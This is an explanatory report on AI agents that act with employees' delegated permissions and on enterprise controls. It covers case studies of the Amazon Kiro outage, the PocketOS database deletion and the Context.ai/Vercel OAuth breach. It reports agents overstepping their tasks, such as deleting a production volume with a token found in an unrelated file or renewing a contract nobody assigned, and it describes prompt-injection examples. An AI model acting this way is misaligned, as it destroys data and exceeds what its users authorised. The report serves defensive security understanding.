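# AI agents with an employee's permissions, and company controls on data and commands

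## Whose permissions an agent uses, and what companies try to control

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out steps toward a goal, using tools such as a browser, a shell (a program that runs typed commands) or a company application. To do office work, an agent needs access to company systems. It usually gets this access from an employee, who gives it a task and lets it use permissions from their own account. These are called delegated permissions, or inherited permissions if the agent can do everything its user can. Companies have rules on where data may go, who may take which actions and which software may run, but they wrote most of those rules for employees and for programs whose steps a developer had fixed in advance.

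### A report for a partner

Suppose an employee asks an agent to prepare a report from internal sales records and send it to a partner company. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of research on what agents may access and do, uses a task like this as its running example.

The agent first needs permission to read the records. When it interprets them, it may already send data outside the company, because the language model often runs on a provider's servers. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, notes that prompts, retrieved text and the results of tool calls may all go to the model provider even when the agent itself runs on the employee's own machine. So the agent needs a second permission, to disclose the records to that provider. To compute totals and draw a chart, it writes and runs a short script, which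 requires permission to execute code on a machine, with whatever files and network connections that machine offers. It may also give the draft to a second agent to check, which discloses the material to another party. Last, it emails the finished report, which requires permission to send company information outside.

The employee typed one sentence and probably thought of it as one permission, but the task needs at least four, and having the first does not grant the last. A payroll clerk, for example, may read salaries but not mail them to a supplier. Reading adds one more reader inside the company, while sending puts a copy where the company cannot get it back. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes permission to read from permission to write in its glossary. It also defines "confinement" as letting a borrowed program have access to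 data while ensuring that it cannot release the data. An agent working on the sales records is a borrowed program in this sense.

Zhou and Zhang define four terms that keep the parts of the problem separate:

- A **permission** is one specific allowed operation or access, such as reading one folder.
- **Authority** is the full scope of what a person or program may reach and bring about. The employee's authority might take in the sales records, the customer database, a shared drive and a mailbox.
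- A **task grant** hands part of the user's authority to the agent, under stated conditions and within company policy. Here it might cover last quarter's records, a summary of them and one named contact at the partner.
- An **approval** is an explicit yes from the user or a designated reviewer, either to one sensitive operation or to a wider grant.

An agent may be technically able to do things it isn't permitted to do. For example, an agent with a mail tool can write to anyone, but only the permissions it has been granted determine whom it may write to.

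The limits in a grant can also disappear between one system and the next. In Zhou and Zhang's version of the task, the user allows the agent to send one summary to Alice, the contact at the partner, and the company's policy file records both limits correctly. The system then issues the agent a mail service credential that carries only a general permission to send mail. The mail service accepts the credential as valid and would deliver a message to Bob as well as to Alice, even though every component has worked as designed. To prevent this, the mail service or another component that handles the request first must check the content and the recipient. In general, the credentials and checks together must prevent any effect that the approved policy forbids.

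### Three ways of giving an agent access

When Michael Scott, who heads information security at the data company Immuta, audits an agent, he first asks what identity it operates under and whether that identity is the agent's own or relies on the user's permissions. He adds in Help Net Security's *Immuta CISO predicts critical AI incidents at major enterprises within 18 months* (2026) that excessive permissions are not uncommon, especially when the agent uses the user's credentials. The identity an agent uses also determines what the company can later reconstruct from its logs.

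An agent can use **the user's live session or password**. The employee logs in, and the agent works in the same browser or terminal. This is the easy default. According to WorkOS, which sells login and access software, the sessions and tokens already exist, so nobody has to build anything, and the agent gets the user's access automatically. Dominik Angerer, chief executive of the software company Storyblok, says in IT Brew's *AI agent data access has risk potential* that most people he knows "just log in with their own user", and the agent then has that user's rights.

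The company's log records the agent's actions under the employee's name. If the agent opens the sales records and sends the report, both entries look like work the employee did by hand. AuthZed, another vendor of access software, says that a coding agent on a laptop submits code as the user, and that an attempt by the agent to destroy the company's main code repository would also appear to come from the user. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Teams Can Manage Agentic AI Risks* lists questions that such records leave open, including who wrote a piece of code and who told the agent to write it. The agent's own history may contain the answers, if the company collects it.

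An agent can use an **OAuth token issued on the user's behalf**, a digital credential that lets one application use another for a user without the user's password. Each token has a scope, the list of operations it permits. For the report, the agent might hold one token for the sales application and another for mail. According to Oso, also a vendor, when the user makes a request, the agent takes the user's token to the identity provider, the service that handles company logins. The identity provider returns a token limited to that user's permissions. The agent then presents this token to the application, which enforces the limits.

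A token can give an agent all of the user's rights or only a small part of them. In Oso's example, an agent drafting a sales email needs the customer database but not the revenue dashboard, even if the employee can open both. In a hypothetical case from WorkOS, a senior engineer with full access to the company's infrastructure asks an agent to "clean up old resources". Using the engineer's token, the agent deletes a copy of a production database.

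The log entry depends on what the token records. If the token names only the employee, the application may be unable to tell the agent's work from the employee's. Red Hat's *When an AI agent acts on your behalf* (2026) recommends a token that also carries an "act claim", a field naming the party that acts for the user. When one agent calls another, the claims are nested, so an investigator can trace every step back through the agents to the person. Red Hat's design refuses any agent request that isn't made on behalf of a user.

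The company can instead give the agent its own account and permissions. OpenAI advises companies to give agents identities distinct from those of their staff, and ITPro's *AI agents are gaining employee-level access* advises the same wherever the platform supports it. The log then identifies the agent, but it may not show who made the request. If thirty people share an agent, all their requests appear under one account unless the company also records the requester. OpenAI's minimum record consists of the initiating person or system, the agent, the task, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the result.

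An agent with its own account can have more access than the employees who use it. An article contributed to The Hacker News by the security vendor Wing compares personal agents with agents shared across an organisation. A personal agent normally stays within its owner's permissions and loses access when the owner does. Companies often give a shared agent broad, lasting permissions that exceed those of any single user, so an employee who cannot open a file may be able to ask the agent for its contents. Agents can also keep access after the reason for it has ended. ITPro describes pilots that go into production with their first token still active, and agents that keep running after the employee who created them has changed jobs. In a survey of 800 IT leaders in the UK and US, which ITPro presents as its contributor's in-house research, only 21 percent of organisations had controls to govern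 accounts that belong to software.

### Controls on data, actions and software

Companies limited what people and programs could do long before agents arrived, and most of the controls they now apply to agents fall into three groups.

The first family of controls covers the movement of data. Data loss prevention (DLP) software looks for sensitive content, such as card numbers or files labeled confidential, and blocks or logs its transfer to places the company has not allowed. Egress control limits which outside addresses a program or machine may contact. Aaron Beardslee, who manages threat research at the security company Securonix, says in IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* that his agents may communicate only on "very specific ports to a very specific target".

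In the report task, a DLP rule could stop an attachment full of customer names, and egress control could stop the script from uploading the records to a file-sharing site. Both are less likely to stop the email itself if the company writes to the partner's address every day and the summary contains nothing the rule recognises. A check on the outgoing email also comes after the model provider has received the records. OpenAI similarly says of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies that an approval step on sending does not undo the reading of sensitive records or close other permitted routes by which they could get out.

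The second family of controls governs actions. A role is a set of permissions attached to a job, so a purchasing clerk can raise an order and a finance manager can pay it. For the most sensitive steps, many companies also require a second person's approval. Saltzer and Schroeder called this idea separation of privilege in a list of design principles, which *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces for a university security course. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than one that needs a single key, because no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons.

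Roles and spending limits do not always catch an agent that exceeds its task. OpenAI describes an invoice-processing agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse. Invoices cannot go out for signature without it, so the agent tries to renew it. The vendor is permitted and the amount is under the limit, but renewing means entering into a contract, which nobody assigned the agent to do. An employee would have recognised a new commitment and asked, and conventional software would have stopped because its rules did not cover the case. OpenAI's remedy is to require independent approval for new commitments and let routine invoices proceed.

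An agent that works inside an employee's session may be able to approve its own actions. Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security vendor TokenCore, argues in Global Security Mag's *Are AI agents the next insider threat?* that consequential actions need a fingerprint on a trusted device, and that approval by email, by popup or by another agent should not count. His company has an interest in that conclusion, but the weakness he describes is real. Human approval also takes staff time. At a Washington event in October 2026, an official of US Customs and Border Protection insisted that a human must always be involved, while Rudolf Rojas of the Department of Agriculture doubted that agencies with shrinking budgets could keep a person at every step, according to MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026). In the survey ITPro carried, a quarter of organisations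 required human review before high-risk AI actions, down from 40 percent six months earlier.

The third family covers software. An allow-list names the programs, commands or destinations that the company permits, and the system refuses everything else. The list that Levchenko reproduced includes the reasoning for this, called fail-safe defaults. A mistake in a list of permitted things usually blocks something legitimate and somebody complains, while a mistake in a list of forbidden things lets something through and may go unnoticed. But a single entry on an allow-list can permit an agent to do a great deal. If a company permits both the agent and Python, it has in effect permitted any script the agent may write.

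A sandbox is an execution environment that confines a program to certain files, processes and network addresses. Meghan Hollis, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, says in IT Brew that a company can build one from familiar parts such as firewall rules and separate network segments, provided it checks for open ports. OpenAI warns that the software connecting a model to its tools does not provide this confinement by itself, and that a shell with unrestricted network access can bypass controls placed higher up. OpenAI also says that all three kinds of control can push employees toward tools with less oversight when they get in the way of legitimate work. Those tools include shadow agents, which employees use for work without the company's approval or knowledge.

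### Least privilege, the confused deputy and prompt injection

Least privilege is the principle that a program or person should have only the "least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", as Saltzer and Schroeder put it in the text that Levchenko reproduced. Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. Companies have never applied the principle strictly to people. According to Infosecurity Magazine, when someone joins, copying an existing set of permissions is simpler than working out a minimal one.

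The permissions a job needs also depend on how the agent goes about it. Zhou and Zhang compare two plans for the report. One processes the approved records locally, and the other retrieves a broader dataset and sends it to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it uses, even though the first would have given the employee an adequate report. They propose that the agent search the plans that meet the required quality for a plan π whose permissions A(π) all lie within the current grant G, or A(π) ⊆ G. If it finds none, the agent can ask for a specific extension of the grant, offer a reduced result or seek clarification.

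A confused deputy is a program led into using its authority for someone who lacks that authority. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computer time-sharing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write in its own system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler overwrote the billing records, even though the user had no permission to write there. Hardy attributed the fault to the compiler having two sources of authority, its own and its user's, and no way to specify which one to use for a given file. A shared agent that works for many employees through its own account is in much the same position.

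Prompt injection is text in a document, web page or message that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives the example of a candidate whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's CV-scoring system to approve it for interview. In the report task, the text might be a line in a sales record asking for a copy to go to Bob. If the agent has inherited the employee's permissions, whoever wrote that line can try to use them. ITPro mentions a demonstration in which researchers manipulated GitHub's agent workflows into fetching information from private code repositories and publishing it in public comments.

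David C doubts that anyone will ever fully fix this. A language model has no internal boundary between instructions and data and only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from the text so far, which makes it an "inherently confusable deputy". He therefore trusts fixed limits outside the model more than filters for suspicious text. He cites a rule of thumb, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose information it is processing. The rule would protect the sales records from a malicious email, but it would also stop the agent from using those records to answer a legitimate one.

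### The comparison with an intern

People who advise companies on agents often compare them to interns. A panel at the Snowflake Summit, a data-industry conference, advised treating agents like "eager but misguided interns", according to Developments Today's *AI agents are crossing from assistance into action*, which draws on reporting by ZDNET. On this view, an intern can be productive when the job has clear limits, the permissions are narrow and a manager answers for the result. The speakers included Mayank Agarwal of Resolve AI and Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password. SiliconANGLE also interviewed Wang at the summit in June 2026 (*Snowflake and 1Password tackle the growing challenge of securing AI agents*).

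OAG's *Treat Agents Like Interns, Not Admins*, a post on the flight-data company's blog, addresses teams that let an agent use their own credentials because it is easier. It argues that an agent should not get administrator access, just as a junior colleague would not get it on the first day. The networking vendor Graphiant also likens AI to an intern, but sees risks in both of the usual arrangements. If the AI has broad permissions of its own, anyone who can reach it may get it to do things they are not allowed to do themselves. Graphiant also considers it unsafe to lend the AI the permissions of whoever is asking. Surace writes in Global Security Mag that agents are "like interns with root access and no fear of HR", root access being unrestricted control of a computer. He thus acknowledges that agents differ from real interns, though people disagree about how much the difference matters.

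## Two production deletions: Amazon's Kiro and PocketOS

In December 2025 a service for Amazon's cloud customers went down in part of China while an engineer was using Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In April 2026 another coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. Both incidents affected production, the systems that customers use. Kiro reportedly had the engineer's permissions, while the agent at PocketOS used a credential that nobody had meant to give it.

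### The Cost Explorer outage

In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Cost Explorer, which customers of Amazon's cloud division AWS use to track their spending, had been down for 13 hours in mid-December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, which relays the newspaper's account, four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro make certain changes. Kiro then decided that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment", meaning the set of machines, settings and running programs behind the service. Rebuilding an environment from nothing is an ordinary fix in testing, but customers of a live service have to wait until the new one works.

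The newspaper also reported that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the person running them and gave them that person's permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval, which a change of this kind normally requires.

On 20 February, Amazon published a rebuttal that GeekWire called unusually pointed. The table compares the report with that rebuttal and with the statements Amazon's spokespeople gave to the press.

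| Point | Financial Times report | Amazon's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A misconfigured role, a fault that could occur with any developer tool or manual action |
| Permissions | The tool had the operator's permissions | The engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" |
| Approval | No second person had to approve | Kiro asks for authorization by default, and peer review is now mandatory for production access |
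| Extent | About 13 hours, one system used by customers | A brief event in one service in one region, with no customer inquiries |
| Second event | An earlier outage involved another tool, Amazon Q Developer | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false" |

Despite the denial in the last row, Amazon accepts that there was a second incident and disputes where it happened. Before the denial, Amazon told the Financial Times that the incident did not affect a customer-facing AWS service. Afterward, a spokesperson told GeekWire that it took place in a part of Amazon outside AWS.

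Both sides agree that Cost Explorer failed in one region of mainland China in December, which Amazon confirmed to the Reuters reporters Palyekar, Sultan and Ghosh. They also agree that an engineer was using an AI tool under a role that allowed more than it should have, and that Amazon made peer review mandatory afterwards. The length of the outage is less certain, because Amazon calls it brief without giving a figure. The account of the deletion also rests on the newspaper's unnamed sources. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* points out that Amazon's rebuttal neither confirmed nor denied that Kiro had deleted a production environment. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in how people understand the incident.

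The two accounts are easier to reconcile than the rebuttal suggests. A misconfigured role and a bad choice by the agent could both have contributed, because an agent that inherits a role also inherits any mistakes in it. The misconfiguration might also explain why nobody else had to approve the change, though Amazon hasn't said so.

Amazon's statements don't establish whether a person authorized the change that caused the outage, as Kiro's default setting requires, or someone had configured Kiro to act without asking. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue "without intervention", which suggests the latter.

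### How PocketOS lost its database

Most of this account of the PocketOS deletion comes from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, an X post by the company's founder, Jer Crane. He wrote it about 30 hours after the deletion, when he was angry with two suppliers and still had no answer about his data. One of those suppliers, the cloud provider Railway, published its own version a few days later in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written by Abdelwahab. He confirms the main events but disagrees with Crane about tokens and backups.

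On Friday 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential mismatch, meaning a login detail was not the one the system expected. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, but it set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a unit of disk storage at Railway. This required a token, which it found in a file unrelated to the task. It sent Railway one command, which deleted the volume containing the production database. Crane says this took nine seconds.

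The backups disappeared with the volume, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane also asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent replied with a list of the rules it had broken, which Crane presents as a written confession. But the model wrote this reply by continuing a conversation that already contained the rules, the deletion and his request for an explanation. The reply is therefore not evidence of the agent's motives when it sent the command. The same is true of its statement that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.

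The reply is still useful because it quotes rules that Crane says are consistent with Cursor's documented instructions and his own project's. One rule forbids destructive git commands unless the user asks for them. Read literally, it did not cover this deletion, because git is a program that tracks versions of code and the agent deleted the volume with a web request to Railway. Crane concludes that written instructions to a model are advisory, and that enforcement has to happen in the systems the agent calls.

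### Why a domain token could delete data

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains through Railway's command-line tool. It was a bearer token, which means the service accepts it from anyone who presents it. Railway checked that the token was valid and then ran the command, as it would have for a company's automated scripts.

Crane writes that nothing in Railway's token-creation process warned him that the token could also delete volumes. He also says that Railway's tokens could not be restricted by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab disputes part of this. He lists four kinds of access, from broadest to narrowest:

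- **Account tokens** reach everything in a customer's account.
- **Workspace tokens** reach one workspace, which suits a team's automated deployments.
- **Project tokens** reach one project and can be narrowed to one environment within it.
- **OAuth access** gives an outside application the permissions that the user has explicitly granted.

The token in the file had account access, the widest available. Abdelwahab concedes that the process did not make the right choice obvious and that the easiest option gave more access than the work required. Narrower tokens existed, but three of the four kinds limit where a token works without limiting what it can do there. Crane had needed a token that could only change domains.

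The command also skipped a protection Railway had already built. *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*, an earlier post by Abdelwahab, describes what happens when a person deletes a volume through the dashboard. Railway first checks that the person is an administrator and, if the account uses it, asks for a second login factor. It then schedules the volume for deletion in 48 hours and emails the administrators. If someone cancels in that time, Railway restores the volume. Otherwise it destroys the data on the physical machine. The code in the post also has a branch that deletes the volume immediately when a request does not ask for the delay.

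Railway's staff knew that its API, the interface through which programs send commands, offered no such delay. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, a customer posting as antjanlaban (2026) reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong one of two volumes with the same command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard. Yet when Crane contacted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, Cooper replied that this "1000% shouldn't be possible".

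### Recovery and changes

On Monday 27 April, Crane posted that Railway had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that the recovery was apparently complete. The recovery contradicts the worst part of Crane's first post, a quotation from Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. Abdelwahab says that Railway also keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and that the deletion had made the ordinary backups look unavailable in the dashboard. He does not say which copy Railway used.

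The full recovery came too late for Saturday's bookings, and it depended on a copy that Crane did not know about and could not restore himself. The customer who had made the same mistake on 13 April asked about a backup from Railway's infrastructure, but the thread closed automatically with no recovery recorded.

Railway changed its API so that every deletion now waits 48 hours, as in the dashboard. A member of its forum confirmed this in reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*. Railway also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to make it clearer what each token can access. It recommends that agents connect through a service that uses short-lived tokens and lets the user pick the projects. Such a service doesn't help while an old account token remains in a file. The PocketOS agent didn't need a special connection because it could send an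 ordinary web request.

Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as promising guardrails that can stop commands that might destroy production environments. He also cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor team member acknowledged a critical bug in a mode meant to keep the agent from acting before approval. When the data was recovered, Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the deletion, and neither company had announced a change in response.

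### An inherited role and a found token

Some readers told Crane that he had given the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*. He is right that he never granted the agent permission to delete a volume. But the agent could read the files on the machine where it worked, including one that held the token. Anyone who can read a bearer token can use it, so being able to read that file in practice let the agent do everything the token allowed.

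This makes the PocketOS case harder to prevent than Amazon's. An administrator at Amazon could have looked up the engineer's role and seen that it was too broad. At PocketOS, Crane had the token but did not know what it could do, and someone reviewing the agent's permissions would have found only a staging task and access to some project files. To discover what else the agent could reach, they would have had to search those files for credentials and work out what each one could do at an outside company.

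A narrower role would probably have prevented the Cost Explorer outage. Amazon attributes the outage to the role, and the newspaper reported that Kiro could do whatever the role permitted. Kyler Middleton, an engineer at the healthcare technology company Veradigm, told TechTarget that engineers should generally not be able to run commands in production. But some engineers need to repair live services, and a role that can never replace a broken component is of little use in an emergency. A more workable role could read and restart things at any time, but would get permission to delete only for a particular repair.

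At PocketOS, a narrower role for the agent's user would have helped only if it had hidden the file, because the token's scope determined what the agent could delete. If the token had been a project token limited to staging, Railway would have refused the agent's attempt to delete the production volume. But Crane wanted the token for managing his services' domains, which customers visit in production. A token limited to production would have worked for that, but it could presumably still have deleted the volume. To prevent the deletion and still let Crane manage domains, Railway would have had to offer a token limited to domain operations.

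### A second person's approval

Many companies require a second person to approve sensitive steps. That rule matters more when an agent acts alone with an engineer's role, because otherwise no person judges the individual step. A second approver would very likely have stopped Kiro if the request had said plainly that the agent was about to delete the environment of a live service. Approval of a vaguer request, such as fixing a configuration problem, would have given much less protection. Amazon's new rule may or may not require approval of the specific action. The Stack observed that Amazon had not specified who counts as a peer, or whether the rule covers production access for an agent. If the reviewer approves an engineer's access for an afternoon and the agent then works freely with that access, the reviewer never sees the deletion.

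No second person could have stepped in at PocketOS, because Railway's API acted on the token alone. An approval prompt in Cursor might have caught the command, but only if it was switched on and somebody read it. Crane wants services like Railway to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name or answering a text message or email. But an agent that can supply a volume's identifier in a command can just as easily supply its name. A text message to a person's phone would be a barrier, while an email would be one only if the agent cannot read the mailbox.

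Coding agents also increase the number of changes that need approval. The Financial Times reported that Amazon had set a target for 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Reviewers do not always keep up. TechTarget reported on a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-scanning software. In the survey, 96 percent did not trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48 percent always checked it before committing it. The analyst James Andersen told TechTarget that developers under pressure to deliver faster give the AI too much latitude.

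Amazon's shopping business ran into this problem in March 2026, after several outages of its website and app. NDTV, citing internal documents seen by Business Insider, reported that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, had announced 90 days of "controlled friction" for changes to about 335 of the most important systems. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes, and it publicly denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. Both accounts can be accurate if the extra checks depend on the system being changed, whatever tool the engineer uses. Basing checks on the system is also more sensible, because a reviewer can tell which system a change affects more reliably than how much of the change an AI wrote.

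### Delayed deletion and separate backups

Delayed deletion and separate backups don't prevent the agent's mistake, but they limit the damage. With the 48-hour delay, the agent's command would have scheduled the deletion, and Crane could have cancelled it on Friday afternoon. The database might still have gone offline for a while, since Railway's procedure includes restoring the volume after a cancellation, but Crane would have had his customers' bookings on Saturday.

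A delay also disrupts work less than an approval requirement. Companies run scripts that create and delete storage many times a day, and these would be useless if they had to wait for a person each time. With a delay, the script can continue immediately while the provider keeps the data for two more days. This protects the data only if someone notices the deletion in time, so the email to administrators matters. An agent that can cancel deletions may also be able to confirm them early, so skipping the delay should require a separate credential.

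A delay would have helped less at Amazon. No report mentions lost data, and the harm to customers was that they couldn't use Cost Explorer during the outage. Keeping the old environment for two days would have shortened the outage only if engineers could have switched back to it. Backups would also have helped less, because they restore data but do not keep a service running while someone rebuilds it.

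After the token itself, a recent backup outside Railway would have made the biggest difference for PocketOS. A backup that the agent has no credentials for protects against both the deletion of a volume and an agent that logs in to the database and erases records one by one. Delayed deletion of volumes helps only in the first case. The backup must be out of the token's reach, and preferably with another provider. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) describes how Google Cloud mistakenly deleted the systems of a fund worth $124 billion. Copies in other Google regions did not prevent the loss, and the fund kept its data because it also had a backup with another company. When the newsletter republished the piece, it added that Google Cloud had blocked Railway's account on 20 May 2026, less than a month after the PocketOS deletion, which took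 Railway offline. A customer whose only backups were at Railway might have been unable to reach them that day.

### User error and agent error

Amazon blamed the December outage on user error, not AI error. The Decoder thinks this explanation fits poorly with the safeguards Amazon added afterwards, but that criticism is weak because peer review, one of those safeguards, is a standard response to human mistakes.

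The defense wrongly treats the two explanations as alternatives. If the Financial Times is right, someone gave an engineer too broad a role, the engineer let an agent use it without supervision, and the agent chose a destructive way to solve a problem. The outage would probably not have happened if any one of these had gone differently. The PocketOS deletion also resulted from mistakes by both the agent and people. The agent chose an action that nobody had requested, Crane had left a powerful token in a file, and Railway had built a command with no undo.

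Amazon is right that a misconfigured role is dangerous with any tool. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April reported it as their own mistake and mentioned no agent. But that customer meant to delete a volume. A script written to fix a credential mismatch would not have looked for another credential and deleted a disk. Like the invoice agent that tried to renew a subscription, the agent at PocketOS took an action that nobody had considered when assigning the permissions. Permissions that were harmless only because no employee would have thought to use them that way are no longer harmless when an agent has them.

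The label "user error" can also cover much of what an AI tool contributed. In one of the retail outages of March 2026, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon classed this as user error too and said the cause was unrelated to AI. It added that its systems had let the error have a broader impact than it should have. That part of the explanation applies regardless of who was at fault.

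Amazon also told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Testing that claim would require comparing how often changes made by agents and by people cause failures on similar systems with similar permissions. Amazon published no such figures with its rebuttal.

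## One employee's consent: Context.ai and the Vercel breach

The token used to delete the PocketOS database was in a file the company could have searched. When an employee connects an AI application to a work account, the vendor usually keeps the token on its own servers, which the employer cannot search. In April 2026 Vercel, which hosts websites and web applications, disclosed that an attacker had reached its systems through Context.ai, a small AI company. Vercel had never bought anything from Context.ai, but a Vercel employee had signed up for the product.

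### What happens when an employee clicks "allow"

Suppose an employee wants an AI tool to make slides from documents in Google Drive. The tool offers a button for connecting a Google account. Google describes the process in its guide for developers:

1. Before any of this, the vendor registers its application with Google. It receives a client ID, which names the application, and usually a client secret, which works like the application's own password.
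2. The button sends the employee's browser to a Google page, along with a list of the scopes the application wants. If the employee is not logged in, Google asks for the password and any second factor the company requires.
3. Google shows a consent screen with the requested permissions. The employee approves each scope individually, according to Google's *How user authorization works*.
4. Google returns a short code, which the vendor's server exchanges for an access token and a refresh token.
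5. The application attaches the access token to every request for data. When that token expires, it uses the refresh token to get a new one.

An access token expires after an hour, according to the programming tutorial *How to Use Google OAuth 2.0 to Access Google APIs with Refresh Token*. A refresh token lasts much longer and lets the application keep working when the employee is away. The tutorial has developers save it in a database. Signing out of Google has no effect on the refresh token, according to *Security Impact of GCP session length on OAuth clients* (2019). It stops working if the user revokes the application's access or if the token goes unused for six months. Changing the password cancels it only if its scopes include Gmail.

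Google checks the password and second factor in step 2, while a person is at the browser. Later requests come from the vendor's server with nobody present, so Google checks the token instead. As at PocketOS, anyone with a copy of the token can use it without a password or a code from a phone. A thief generally also needs the client secret to renew access with a stolen refresh token, but the vendor's server uses both, so a break-in there may expose both.

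Google advises developers to request each scope only when the application needs it. For example, a program that can save events should request access to the calendar when the user presses "Add to Calendar". This advice is hard to apply to an agent, because neither the vendor nor the employee knows which applications the next task will involve. Asking for everything at sign-up is more convenient, but it gives the vendor far more access than most tasks use.

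### From Context.ai to Vercel's customers

Context.ai released its AI Office Suite in June 2025. The company's *Security Update* (2026), published on 19 April, describes the suite as a consumer workspace where agents helped build presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications through a service run by another company.

In March 2026 Context.ai discovered an intruder in the Amazon cloud environment behind the suite. It hired the security company CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected, and shut down the product. It concluded only in April, using information from Vercel, that the intruder had "likely" also taken some users' OAuth tokens. One of these tokens appears to have given access to Vercel's Google Workspace, the Google service that companies use for mail and files. Context.ai says that at least one Vercel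 employee had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions.

According to Vercel's security bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google Workspace account and used it to get into the employee's Vercel account. From there the attacker got into one of Vercel's environments, then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables, which are settings that a program reads when it runs. They often include database passwords and keys to other services. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said in Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* (2026) that Vercel encrypts all of these variables in storage but lets customers designate some as "non-sensitive". Vercel can turn those back into readable text, and the attacker read them. The company had no evidence that the attacker had read any variables marked sensitive, according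 to Techzine's *Vercel hit by attack via compromised AI tool*.

Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls the breach a double supply chain attack, because the intruder went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and through Vercel to reach Vercel's customers. Vercel first notified a limited group of customers and later found a small number of other affected accounts. It told customers to replace the exposed credentials and warned that deleting a Vercel project was not enough, because stolen credentials might still give access to the customer's production systems. Vercel found no tampering with the code packages it publishes and has since closed the incident.

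Neither Context.ai nor Vercel explains how the attacker got from the token to control of the employee's account. The token wasn't the account's password and would not by itself log anyone in to Vercel. A token that can read mail could expose login links and password-reset messages, for example, but neither company has said that this happened. Context.ai says Vercel's own settings appear to have allowed the employee to grant such broad permissions, while Vercel attributes the incident to the compromise at Context.ai and does not mention the permissions the employee granted.

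Securonix (2026) traces the intrusion into Context.ai to an employee who downloaded malicious scripts for the game Roblox in February 2026 and infected a computer with Lumma Stealer, a program that steals saved passwords and session data. Trend Micro's account also starts with a Lumma infection in about February, though an earlier edition dated the start of the intrusion to around June 2024, a year before Context.ai released the suite. Neither Vercel's bulletin nor Context.ai's statement of 19 April mentions malware, so the infection remains a finding by outside researchers. Because the stolen tokens worked, Arcade, which sells software that connects agents to other applications, infers that either Context.ai had not encrypted them or the intruder could also reach the key. Techzine reported that someone was offering alleged Vercel data for two million dollars, which Vercel had not confirmed.

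### Access that outlasted the sign-up

None of these accounts describes an agent doing anything wrong. No model misread an instruction or chose a destructive command, and the attack would have worked the same way against a calendar tool with the same token. Agents matter here because they give a vendor a reason to ask for broad access and to keep it while the user is away. (Agents that employees install on their own machines may keep such tokens there instead.)

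The employee was allowed to read company mail and files, and could give an outside company the same access in a few clicks. The process did not require anyone else at Vercel to know. The grant did not depend on whether the employee still used the suite. Context.ai shut down its servers in March, but that alone would not have cancelled tokens the intruder had already copied, because Google decides whether a token is valid.

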